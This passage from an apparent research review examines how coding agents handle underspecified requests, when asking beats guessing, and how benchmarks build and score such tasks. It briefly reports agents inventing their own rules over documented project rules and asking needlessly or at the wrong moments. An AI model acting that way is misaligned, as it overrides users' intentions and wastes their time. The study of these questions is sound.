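| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes of developer pushback | GPT-5.4 | An ambiguous, underspecified or inconsistent instruction was a cause | 15.4% |
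| Ehsani and colleagues | 1,598 prompts to ChatGPT | Two researchers | Missing context or specifications, unclear instructions, or several problems at once | 27.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 383 follow-ups before a syntax error disappeared | Two annotators | The user added instructions or context | 23.5% |

Counting conversations instead of prompts can change the result considerably. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, 21% of prompts lacked context, but 33% of conversations contained at least one such prompt. The result also depends on what the assistant can see, since ChatGPT users had to paste in code that an agent would find itself. None of these studies tested whether an expert with the repository open would still have to guess. OpenAI's annotators judged something close to that, and a majority of them flagged roughly 13% of GitHub issues.

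No representative figure exists for the share of agent prompts that are underspecified. *AgentLogs* (2026) could provide a broader sample. It contains 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular GitHub repositories, including the developers' requests, but nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot agent and none came from private company code. Judges would have to read each request alongside the repository as it stood at the time, because the same fetchUserData prompt can be complete in one project but lack its most important detail in another.

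## When to ask, when to look it up and when to assume

An agent that notices a gap in a request has to weigh guessing against asking. Let $p$ be the chance that its best guess is right, $q$ the chance that the work succeeds once the user has answered, and $c$ the question cost. Asking pays when

$$q - c > p$$

that is, when the answer improves the chance of success by more than the question costs. For the comparison to make sense, $c$ has to be a fraction of the damage that a wrong result would do. If a question takes two minutes of the user's attention and a mistake would cost 100 minutes, $c$ is 0.02.

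### A date format and a database migration

Suppose again that a user wants a date column in an exported file, but this time the project has no other exports to copy. The agent has a 90% chance of guessing the format correctly. Asking would raise that to 98% but take two minutes. If the user would spot a wrong format immediately and need five minutes to get it fixed, then $c$ is 2/5, or 0.4. Asking is worth 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58, well below the 0.9 for guessing, so the agent should guess. The expected time lost is half a minute for guessing and just over two minutes for asking.

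Now suppose the user wants duplicate customers removed from a live database, but doesn't say which record to keep when two share an email address. The chances are the same as before, and asking still takes two minutes. But if the agent deletes the wrong records, someone will have to restore them from a backup and reconcile them with every order placed since, which might take two working days, or 960 minutes. That makes $c$ about 0.002, so asking comes out ahead, 0.978 to 0.9. The expected loss is 96 minutes if the agent guesses and about 21 if it asks.

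With these chances, a two-minute question saves time on average whenever a mistake would waste more than 25 minutes. In practice, an agent has to estimate $p$, and if it is overconfident it will skip questions it should have asked. The value of $q$ depends on the user. If the user can't supply the missing detail, $q$ is no higher than $p$ and even a question that took no time would be pointless. Training can distort the comparison too, since a reward that counts only passed tests leaves out most of the time lost to questions and mistakes.

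Looking something up raises $p$ without taking any of the user's time, so the agent should usually search first and then decide whether to ask. In the migration example, a comment in the code might raise $p$ to 0.97. Asking would still be worthwhile, because the remaining one-point improvement saves an expected 9.6 minutes.

The agent can also proceed and state its assumption. A wrong guess about the date format was quick to fix only because the user would notice it at once. If the agent says nothing and the wrong dates flow into a partner's system for a week, the repair might take two hours. Then $c$ falls to about 0.017 and asking beats guessing, 0.963 to 0.9. Stating the assumption in one sentence of the closing message can keep the repair short, provided the user reads it. Such a note helps much less after a migration has deleted the records. In that case the agent would have to state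 its assumption before running the migration and wait for approval, which amounts to asking, although it could write the migration and test it on a copy while it waits.

### The case for assuming

A question takes time to answer and also interrupts the user's work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) cites research on human work from 2004 and 2008, which found that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing and that people take time to recover from a badly timed one.

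Asking a question wastes much more time if the user has walked away. Claude Code's question tool stops the agent until the user answers, so a question asked three minutes into an unattended hour wastes the other 57 minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

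Most of these users are probably still nearby. The median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. Experienced users also interrupted more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they watch the work. An agent left unattended for an hour has a strong reason to assume rather than ask, but that situation isn't typical of ordinary use.

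Agents can also avoid many questions by checking the project. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 100 SWE-chat sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project.

A draft can bring out requirements that no question would, because people often don't know what they want until they see something they don't want. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark in which the simulated user starts with only a partial understanding of the task and reacts to the problems that each submission causes. The model Kimi-K3 met every requirement on 21.9% of tasks with its first submission and on 59.4% by its fourth. This improvement can take three rounds of complaints, so the argument for drafting is strongest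 when the agent can produce a draft in a minute and the user can judge it quickly.

### When vaguer prompts produced better code

Leaving out a detail can even improve the result. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on altered versions of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench, a set of longer programming-contest problems. Removing one constraint from each problem lowered the average success rate by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Replacing precise words with vaguer ones lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points, respectively.

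Many individual results changed even though the averages moved little. On LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording broke an average of 43 working solutions per model and repaired 41 broken ones. One problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The right answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the longest route between two cities. Given the original text, a model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 on the sample, where the answer is 11. After the researchers deleted a line limiting each road's length to a billion, the model used the correct method. They think the limit, together with a warning about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store), had led it to the wrong method.

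Akli and colleagues attribute most of the improvements to removing such misleading cues. Of the repairs they examined after deleting constraints, they attributed 39% to removing a constraint that had prompted the wrong way of reading the input and 35% to removing one that had prompted the wrong algorithm.

These explanations are plausible for individual problems, but there is little evidence of a systematic benefit. The researchers found 69 problems that at least two models solved only after the wording was made vaguer, and 27 that at least two models solved only after a constraint was removed. Counting each model separately, there were 411 and 294 such solutions. If these were spread at random over the 1,055 problems, about 58 and 30 problems would have two or more. Much of the apparent agreement between models could therefore be the random variation that any rewording causes.

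The study gives little support for guessing a requirement that is truly missing. LiveCodeBench problems repeat much of their information in examples and format descriptions, so a model can often recover the information in a deleted line. HumanEval problems repeat much less, and deletions did real harm there. An agent that can search a repository may be closer to the LiveCodeBench case, but only for details that the repository contains.

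### The case for asking

A wrong guess wastes more work the longer the agent builds on it. Gulati and colleagues compared the actions an agent took before it received a missing detail with those in a run with the complete request. On coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, an average of 0.7 actions had no counterpart in the complete-request run when the detail came a tenth of the way through, and 10.4 when it came nine tenths of the way through. They treat these counts as an upper limit on wasted actions, since some may have been useful exploration.

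The user may also have no way to see the guess. In an example from Liu and colleagues, payments in an online shop often time out, so the user asks for code that retries them. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that assumes the payment failed will write a retry that runs without errors but charges customers twice. The user approved the change without knowing that it contained an assumption and will probably learn about it from customer complaints.

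How long a mistake stays hidden matters as much as whether the agent can undo it. Anthropic's analysis classed only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public interface as irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but this doesn't mean that most wrong guesses do little harm. A mistaken edit to a payment module is presumably reversible by this standard, yet nobody will reverse it until someone notices the double charges.

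### How late an answer still helps

Gulati and colleagues measured how much an answer helps at different points in a run. They took 84 underspecified tasks from *LHAW* and supplied the missing information at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the length of a typical run with the complete request. They switched off the agent's own question tool, so the results don't depend on whether a model detects that information is missing. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use outside tools.

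| Missing detail | No answer | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas: input data | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-bench Pro: goal | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-bench Pro: input data | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-bench Pro: constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early recovered nearly all the lost performance, and learning it halfway through recovered almost none. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If $V(t)$ is the value of an answer at time $t$, and $C(t)$ is the share of actions up to then that depended on the missing detail, then

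$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

Nearly every action depends on the goal, so $C$ rises quickly and an answer about the goal soon loses its value. A missing data source affects only the steps that use the data.

The bound assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done. In a repository it usually can, which may be why late answers lost less of their value on SWE-bench Pro. There, even an answer delivered 90% of the way through beat no answer for every kind of missing detail. For coding, this contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The clearest harm was on MCP-Atlas, where late information about the input data lowered success from 33% to 25%. The samples are small, with only 18 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the results are noisy enough that the 100% in the table exceeds the score with the complete request.

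In 300 further sessions on simulated office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that the models ask too late about goals. That conclusion relies on curves from other tasks, because on the office tasks, information about the goal made no reliable difference at any point, even a tenth of the way in.

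The best time for a coding agent to ask is probably after a short search of the repository and before the first substantial edit. By then the agent can skip questions it can answer from the code, and it has little work to throw away. A question that comes up later is still worth asking if the detail matters.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

In the payment example, the user hasn't read the logs, so they can't say whether timed-out payments have gone through, and asking them won't help. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should therefore treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs and combine it with evidence from the project. They distinguish the stated requirements, which reflect the user's partial understanding, from the true requirements, which the project imposes. An agent should satisfy the true requirements even where the stated ones don't mention them.

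Their benchmark, TiGanEval, tests this on 64 software and research tasks with five true requirements each. The opening instruction never states more than two of these, and in 39% of tasks it states none, but the agent can discover every requirement from the code, the records or its own experiments. When the instruction listed all five requirements, the eight strongest models met them all on 61 to 83% of tasks. With only the opening instruction, their success rates on the first submission were 53 to 67 percentage points lower.

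The agents had often seen the evidence they needed. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts. In 21 of them, the agent ran a test whose output showed the violation but never made an edit to fix it. In another 25, the agent invented its own rule instead of following one the project documented, and kept using the invented rule across submissions.

Those 25 cases also show the risk in the argument, since an agent allowed to look past the wording of a request can just as easily replace the user's intentions with its own. Still, models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission when the prompt told them to treat the instruction as evidence than when it told them to follow it literally.

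The benchmark can't show how often an agent will find the answer by looking, because its designers made sure the agent always could. In the real sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed, 48% of the useful later requirements could not have been inferred from the project. For those, the agent would have to ask the user or produce something the user can react to.

### Remembering earlier answers

A coding agent needs to ask some questions only once. Data can be rescaled in two standard ways, for example, and a user who says "normalize" may always mean the same one. A colleague would soon learn which. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a new request from a simulated user, along with transcripts of five earlier sessions in which that user had left out the same kinds of detail each time. With the transcripts, the share of tasks that the models solved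 in their first reply rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points, and the share they solved within eight replies rose by 6.8.

Much of this had little to do with knowing the user. For three of the models, the researchers also tried transcripts from other users:

| Solved in the first reply | No history | Other users' sessions | Same user's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
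| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

GPT-5.5 got nearly all of its improvement from strangers' sessions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to general patterns of coding and dialogue. The transcripts may, for instance, have led the model to write code at once instead of opening with a question. Only GLM-5.2 gained much from having the right user's history.

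Adding a model call to check whether the earlier sessions settle the new request raised GPT-5.5's first-reply rate further, to 44.3%, and changed the model's eventual success rate by at most a point. Mem0, a general-purpose memory system that extracts and retrieves facts, lowered the first-reply rate to 11.7%.

Memory systems may be particularly bad at remembering users' preferences about being asked questions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether personal assistants remember when a user wants to be contacted. With three common kinds of memory, the assistants picked the right preference about half the time, no better than with no memory. In one case, every system had stored the user's objection to being contacted, but only the file-based memory gave it to the assistant. A developer who has told an agent to stop asking about formatting could easily be asked about it again the next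 week.

### What Claude Code and Codex do

Claude Code has a dedicated tool, AskUserQuestion, for asking the user multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* distinguishes these questions from requests for permission, such as a check before the agent deletes files. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* describes the tool as the company's third attempt at a design. Claude can call it at any point, but Anthropic prompts it to do so mainly in planning mode, where the agent and the user work out what to build before the agent changes any code.

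OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a planning mode, as *SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes. Questions help most during planning, before the agent has built anything on a guess. But a good plan depends on the agent recognizing what is missing. *SpecBench* gave agents early design proposals from five large open-source projects and asked them to find the flaws that expert reviewers had raised. The best agent scored 44.4%. That score may somewhat understate the agent's ability, because agents got no credit for valid objections that the reviewers hadn't made.

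Liu and colleagues also tried adding a planning phase on TiGanEval, but it didn't help. The rate at which Kimi-K3 met every requirement on its first submission fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 25.0% to 21.9%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. The instructions for this phase may differ from those in commercial products, so the result is more useful as a caution about planning in general than as a measurement of Claude Code or Codex.

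Anthropic's usage data, from late 2025 and early 2026, give some idea of how often Claude Code asks in practice. It stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. Claude itself sorted the reasons for a large sample of stops and interruptions:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
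|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical context | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | The agent was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
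| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 13% probably understates how many stops dealt with underspecified requests, since a choice between approaches often reflects something the user left open. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. The data don't show how often this happens. Some of the 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections must have answered questions that Claude Code should have asked. Others corrected mistakes it could have avoided by reading the code, and Anthropic's categories don't separate the two.

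## Removing details from complete tasks to make test cases

Records of real sessions seldom show whether an agent should have asked a question, because nobody wrote down everything the user wanted. Researchers therefore usually take a task with a complete description, remove details from the description and keep the original tests. They then know exactly what is missing, and the tests still check for the result originally described.

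SWE-bench contains many naturally vague issues, but Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues left them out of *Ambig-SWE* because none has a verified complete version. Without one, they could not have told whether an agent did better after asking a question because the answer filled a real gap or because something else helped. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, add that altering existing tasks allows a direct comparison with the clear wording.

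Three of the five collections in the table below alter short exercises. Wu and Fard rewrote theirs by hand. Larbi and colleagues used a language model, as did Li, Wu and Chang (2026) in *ClarEval*. The other two collections, *Ambig-SWE* and a later set by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, alter GitHub issues.

| Collection | Complete tasks | Who rewrote them | Altered versions | Human review |
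|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalComm | 164 HumanEval exercises | A software engineer | 762 | A second engineer |
| Larbi and colleagues | 1,138 exercises from HumanEval and MBPP | GPT-4 | Three per exercise | Five researchers, who read them all |
| *ClarEval* | 750 exercises and contest problems | GPT-4o | 2,250 | Three engineers |
| *Ambig-SWE* | 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 500 | A qualitative check |
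| Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig | The same 500 issues | GPT-5 | 1,500 | 50 versions checked by hand |

### Altering short exercises

Wu and Fard required each change to make a clarifying question necessary for writing the correct code. They wrote ambiguous, inconsistent and incomplete versions of each exercise, then combined two of these defects wherever that produced a new description. Only 34 exercises have a version that is both inconsistent and incomplete, because deleting part of a description often removed the contradiction too. The work took about 130 hours, or ten minutes per altered version.

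Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 write an incomplete, a contradictory and an ambiguous version of each exercise. One exercise asks for the volume of a triangular prism, and its incomplete version omits the word "triangular". Given this version, a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input, which made it useless for the original purpose. Reviewers found 85% of GPT-4's descriptions natural and saw the intended defect in 93%. The researchers repaired the rest by hand until the reviewers accepted everything.

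Some defects aren't worth asking about, though. In one example from the instructions to GPT-4, a request for a list "sorted in ascending order" becomes one for a "sorted version", and few programmers would ask which order to use.

The reviewers for *ClarEval* applied a stricter test, checking whether each request was impossible to solve without making assumptions. GPT-4o had written three versions of each problem, one without the goal, one without the technical constraints and one with a vague word in place of a precise term. About 12% had to be rewritten or removed. Li, Wu and Chang describe the source of their problems inconsistently, citing 150 HumanEval exercises and 600 LiveCodeBench problems in one passage but only HumanEval in others. The first account fits the total of 2,250 cases better, since HumanEval has only 164 exercises, too few to produce that many with three versions of each.

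### Reducing GitHub issues

For *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each issue. The prompt required text "abstract enough that a code agent would not be able to solve the issue", but clear enough to convey the general problem. The summaries varied in how much detail they left out. In one case, GPT-4o named the Astropy class at fault, InheritDocstrings, and explained that it fails on properties because its function checks miss them. An agent can look that class up, so it hardly needs to ask. In another case, GPT-4o wrote that a method fails on a certain kind of input but didn't name the method.

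A summary drops many details at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed chosen kinds of information instead:

1. GPT-5 read the issue, together with the developers' solution and tests, and marked which of the six categories of information were present.
2. The researchers picked one to three of those categories at random.
3. GPT-5 rewrote the issue without them. Its instructions were to write like a real developer and not to mention that anything was missing.

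They repeated this to get three versions of each issue, each with a different selection of details hidden. They checked 50 versions by hand to see whether GPT-5 had removed the right information, kept the rest and produced a plausible issue, but they don't give a pass rate. Even if all 50 were sound, as many as 6% of the full set could still be faulty.

### One issue before and after

The worked example comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Whenever a user added a structured array (an array whose rows have several named fields) to an Astropy table, the library converted it to a special class called NdarrayMixin. The person who filed the issue thought an earlier change had made this conversion unnecessary. GPT-5 had to hide the version information, the external references and the expected behaviour.

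| | Original issue | Reduced issue |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin" | "Consider removing automatic wrapping of structured arrays in the tabular container" |
| Why now | Change #12644 made the conversion unnecessary | Support for structured arrays has improved |
| Proposal | Warn users first, then delete the conversion code in version 5.2 | Re-evaluate whether the wrapping is still needed |
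| Result | From 5.2, the array becomes an ordinary Column | Some users expect "a plain structured column" |

The developers resolved the issue by deleting the conversion code. Their hidden test adds structured arrays to a table with and without the NdarrayMixin class and compares the results. An agent that only added the warning would leave the old behaviour in place, so it should fail the test.

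The right choice depends on the schedule in the original proposal. The agent can find the project's current version in the repository, but probably not the version the developers had picked for the change. The author of the issue could tell the agent which version that was. So far, this looks like a good test case.

The rewrite has several faults, however. Its title still proposes removing the conversion, so an agent could do that and pass without asking anything. GPT-5 also dropped the two-step proposal, which contained implementation details it was supposed to keep. The same sentences conveyed the version, the expected behaviour and the implementation, so GPT-5 could hardly remove one and keep the others. Finally, GPT-5 ended the text with a list of open questions. One is what notice or transition plan users would need, which reveals that the schedule is missing.

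Because GPT-5 was shown the solution and tests, its list of what the issue contained also includes details from them, such as a note that the solution deletes the conversion code. If a category appears only in the solution or tests, hiding it removes nothing from the issue.

### Checking that a case works

A reduced task is useful only if the missing detail changes the behaviour that the tests check. In *LHAW*, a language model first estimates this by giving each piece of information two scores, each of them 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is high if removing the detail would cause failure, and guessability is high if the agent could infer it from context. The best candidates for removal have the highest value of

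$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

Agents then attempt each reduced task several times. A case is outcome-critical if they never succeed, divergent if they succeed at least once but their results vary, and benign if they always succeed. In benign cases, agents don't need to ask about the missing detail. Of the 100 *LHAW* cases from SWE-Bench Pro, 31 are outcome-critical, 34 are divergent and 35 are benign.

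These labels depend partly on luck. An agent that solves a reduced task 20% of the time will still fail three attempts in a row about half the time. The labels also depend on the agents used, since a better one may find or guess a detail that the others missed.

*LHAW* excludes cases in which the removal creates a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from a request to find users aged 18 to 34 turns it into a request to find all users. When every attempt fails the tests in the same way, a language model judges whether the agents did what the new wording asked. This rule is fair to the agents, who had no hint that anything was missing, but it would probably also exclude cases of semantic collapse such as MBPP/294, the exercise with the mixed list. Users would find such cases especially hard to notice.

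The agent must also be unable to recover the detail from the repository. Deleting a sentence from the request leaves any copies of that information in the documentation, existing tests or error messages. *LHAW* alters only the request and relies on its trials to show when agents have found the answer elsewhere. *AM-Bench* uses a more thorough procedure for writing tasks, which compares the complete and reduced versions across the request and the agent's tools, including the tools' descriptions, outputs and error messages. It also keeps the notes on each removal outside the agent's workspace.

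The user must be able to supply the removed detail, which is a reasonable assumption if it was in the text they originally wrote. In the full condition of *Ambig-SWE*, however, the agent also receives the developers' later discussion of the issue, which Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues added to widen the difference in knowledge between the full and hidden conditions. The drop in performance from the full to the hidden condition therefore reflects the missing discussion as well as the text that GPT-4o removed. The discussion may also contain decisions that the original reporter knew nothing about.

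### Complete versions as controls

The complete version of a task shows whether the agent can do it at all, and any question the agent asks about that version counts as needless. *LHAW* includes a SWE-Bench Pro task only if it has at least three FAIL_TO_PASS tests and each of three models solved the complete version at least once in three attempts. That left 100 of 731 tasks. The filter favours easier tasks, but it also removes those whose tests no reasonable solution would pass.

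*Ambig-SWE* instead relies on OpenAI's screening to establish that the 500 issues are complete. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models compare each task's text with its tests. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for tests that enforce unstated details. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, the models caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The top 30 entries on the benchmark's leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

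If an agent fails such a task in the full, hidden and interactive conditions, the task adds nothing to either of the differences used to calculate the gap closed, so the measure doesn't change. Such tasks do more harm when researchers count needless questions, because an agent that notices an unstated detail in a supposedly complete issue and asks about it will lose marks for a good question.

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revised the original benchmark by repairing or retiring faulty material, which affected 480 tasks, or 66% of the original set. Tasks written from scratch can also be incomplete. *TestJack* (2026) identifies underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose creators wrote and reviewed the prompts themselves. A builder can add the missing details to the complete version of a task, but may give away too much. *Between Spoilers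 and Guesswork* (2026) distinguishes hints about which interfaces the tests require from hints about how the developers implemented the solution.

### Natural and synthetic vagueness

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's summaries with SWE-bench issues that OpenAI's annotators had marked as underspecified. The natural issues contained more code, error messages and file references. They were also more likely to include reproduction steps, links and unfinished sentences, and no feature was more typical of the summaries than of the natural issues.

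The researchers also compared each summary with the original issue. On average, a summary contained only 18% of the issue's words, and half the summaries contained at most 3% of the issue's named entities. The researchers write that they told GPT-4o to preserve specific terminology, but their published prompt contains no such instruction.

In their defence, they point out that some natural issues are just as vague. One SymPy issue contains only a request to implement ASCII printing for singularity functions. This shows that extreme vagueness occurs, but not that it is typical. On average, the 112 underspecified issues that Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig classified lacked fewer than two kinds of information. A summary that removes nearly everything probably exaggerates how much missing information hurts an agent, and it should also make the omission easier to notice.

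Most requests that developers type to coding agents state only the problem, so the summaries seem less extreme by comparison. But developers can also paste in an error trace, and the summaries tend to omit that kind of material. For testing an agent that will be used inside an editor, it might be better to keep the error output and remove the description of the desired behaviour.

A request can sound natural and still lack a detail that hardly any developer would leave out, so ratings of naturalness don't show whether an omission is realistic. For *ClarEval*, two experts rated 50 altered requests at 4.12 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.25 for real questions from Stack Overflow. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 50 requests are too few to show that the two kinds are equally natural.

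### Remembered fixes and telltale wording

An agent may pass a task with a detail removed because its model learned that detail in training. One *Ambig-SWE* issue concerned how a program should interpret two-digit years. After exploring little of the code, the open-weight model Qwen 3 Coder quoted web standards from memory, called the existing cutoff of 70 arbitrary and wrote a correct fix.

Prior knowledge raises an agent's score in the hidden condition. A correct, specific detail that appears nowhere in the request, the repository or the output of a program the agent ran is a sign of such knowledge. The detail may come from general knowledge of web standards, which would also help with a new project, or from a memory of the published fix, which would not. It is hard to tell the two apart from one transcript.

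Comparing old issues with new ones gives better evidence. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues found models did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench. Differences in difficulty could explain part of that drop, so the most informative comparison would use issues of similar difficulty that developers resolved after the model's training cutoff.

The wording of a reduced task can also reveal that something is missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, people wrote all the complete issues and GPT-4o wrote all the reduced ones, so an agent could tell them apart by length and tone without understanding either. Most of the models in the original experiments failed to distinguish them reliably, despite what the researchers call a stark difference. But a model rewarded during training for asking about GPT-4o's summaries may learn to ask whenever a request is short and abstract. It would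 then question brief requests that are complete and overlook a missing requirement in a long, untidy bug report. Testing it on both kinds of request would expose the problem.

Odd phrasing has the same effect. One of GPT-4's ambiguous exercises describes a triangular prism as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", which a developer is unlikely to write. *LHAW* largely avoids this by deleting one or two pieces of a request and leaving the rest in the original words. *LHAW* also tried replacing details with vague phrases such as "the file". Agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about these phrases, whereas deletions may have made the gap easier to notice. An agent that passes tests based on deletions may therefore still miss the gaps in the vaguer requests that people actually write.

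## Simulating the user who answers

When an agent asks for a detail that researchers have removed from a task, a simulated user usually answers, because recruiting people to answer every question in every run would be expensive and hard to repeat. Researchers have to decide what information the simulated user has, how much it may reveal, and what it replies when it has no answer. Each decision can raise or lower an agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

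### The proxy in Ambig-SWE

For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o play the GitHub user who reported the issue. It had the full text of the issue and gave short answers to questions directly related to it. If a question was unrelated or GPT-4o was unsure, it had to reply "I don't have that information". The prompt allowed three exchanges, but an agent could ask several questions in one message, and Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions per task.

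One reduced issue didn't name the failing method. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method it was, and the proxy answered Header.fromstring. When Llama 3.1 asked about workarounds for a different issue, the proxy gave the standard refusal.

That refusal keeps GPT-4o from inventing requirements, but a real user could often be more helpful. If the agent asked about a case that the issue doesn't mention, the person who reported the issue might decide on the spot or say that either option is fine. After the standard refusal, the agent can't tell whether the user has no preference or the question was irrelevant.

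In other respects the proxy has more information than a reporter would. Its prompt contains the developers' later discussion and a list of the files that need changing, although Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that it answers only from the issue and so preserves the limits of what the reporter knew. In a case like the scikit-learn deprecation warning, a proxy that can see the later discussion might repeat wording that nobody had chosen when the user filed the report. When Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where a faulty Astropy class was, the proxy gave the path, astropy/utils/misc.py.

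Most models did better on the issues where they obtained file locations:

| Model | Issues where it obtained file locations | Solved without them | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |

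The agents chose when to ask for locations, so the issues in the two right-hand columns may differ in difficulty. If the locations explain the whole difference, they added about 3 points to Haiku's overall success rate, 2 to Sonnet 3.5's and less than 1 to Sonnet 4's. For DeepSeek-V2, they would account for a much larger share, 2.6 points of an overall rate of about 7%, and on issues where it didn't get them, it did worse than in the hidden condition. The last two rows need extra caution because they imply overall rates of about 62% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 55% for Qwen 3 Coder, while the paper's text gives 41.8% and 46%.

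The file list also distorts the measure of how much of the gap an agent closes. In the full condition, the agent gets the issue and the developers' discussion but no list of files, so the proxy can supply information that even the full request lacks. An agent could therefore, in principle, close more than 100% of the gap. Anyone reusing this design should either take the list away from the proxy or add it to the full condition.

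Vijayvargiya and colleagues say they wanted a controlled way to inject information rather than a realistic user, and they acknowledge that the proxy may be more cooperative than real people. That choice is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can use an answer, but it makes the results much less useful for predicting how often a real user could give one.

### Reviewing each reply

A simulated user needs stricter rules when it has more information that the agent lacks. In *SWE-Clar*, the simulated client has the complete requirements for a software project, including how to call each function and what it should return. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client must ask which part to discuss first, and may not pick a part itself and recite the requirements for it. The client answers a focused question fully, including all the necessary conditions, and confirms or corrects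 any design the agent proposes.

Li and colleagues added a supervisor, a separate agent that checks each draft reply against the requirements. It looks for errors, missing information the coding agent asked for, and new requirements unrelated to the question. The supervisor sends faulty drafts back to the client with an explanation, and the coding agent sees only the approved version.

The supervisor sent back the replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, or 12.7%. Li and colleagues compared the first and final versions of those replies with the task's reference material:

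| First draft | Approved reply | Share of the 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 46.0% |
| Right | Right | 43.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% |

The review therefore corrected about 258 replies and spoiled about 16, a net improvement in 5.5% of all replies. This could matter a lot, because an agent has to pass every acceptance test to complete a task, and a single wrong answer may make it fail one. Many of the drafts that were already right had presumably revealed too much or too little, but the figures don't separate the two.

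The comparison leaves out the 3,857 replies that the supervisor approved at once, so it doesn't show how many errors the supervisor missed. The standard set-up uses GPT-5.6 Luna for both the client and the supervisor, so the two probably misread some requirements in the same way. A supervisor built on a different model might catch more of these errors.

Even a perfectly accurate simulated client of this kind would be unusual, because it has every requirement before the first question and never changes its mind. This keeps the task identical for every agent, but the real clients on Upwork were still adding requirements well into their conversations.

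### Users who speak without being asked

A simulated user that only answers questions can't correct an agent that never asks any. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated users from 109 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Each one has a description of what the original developer wanted and what led them to step in. After every turn by the agent, the simulated user chooses among five actions: stay silent (the default), ask a question, redirect the work, add a requirement, or tell the agent to check something outside the conversation.

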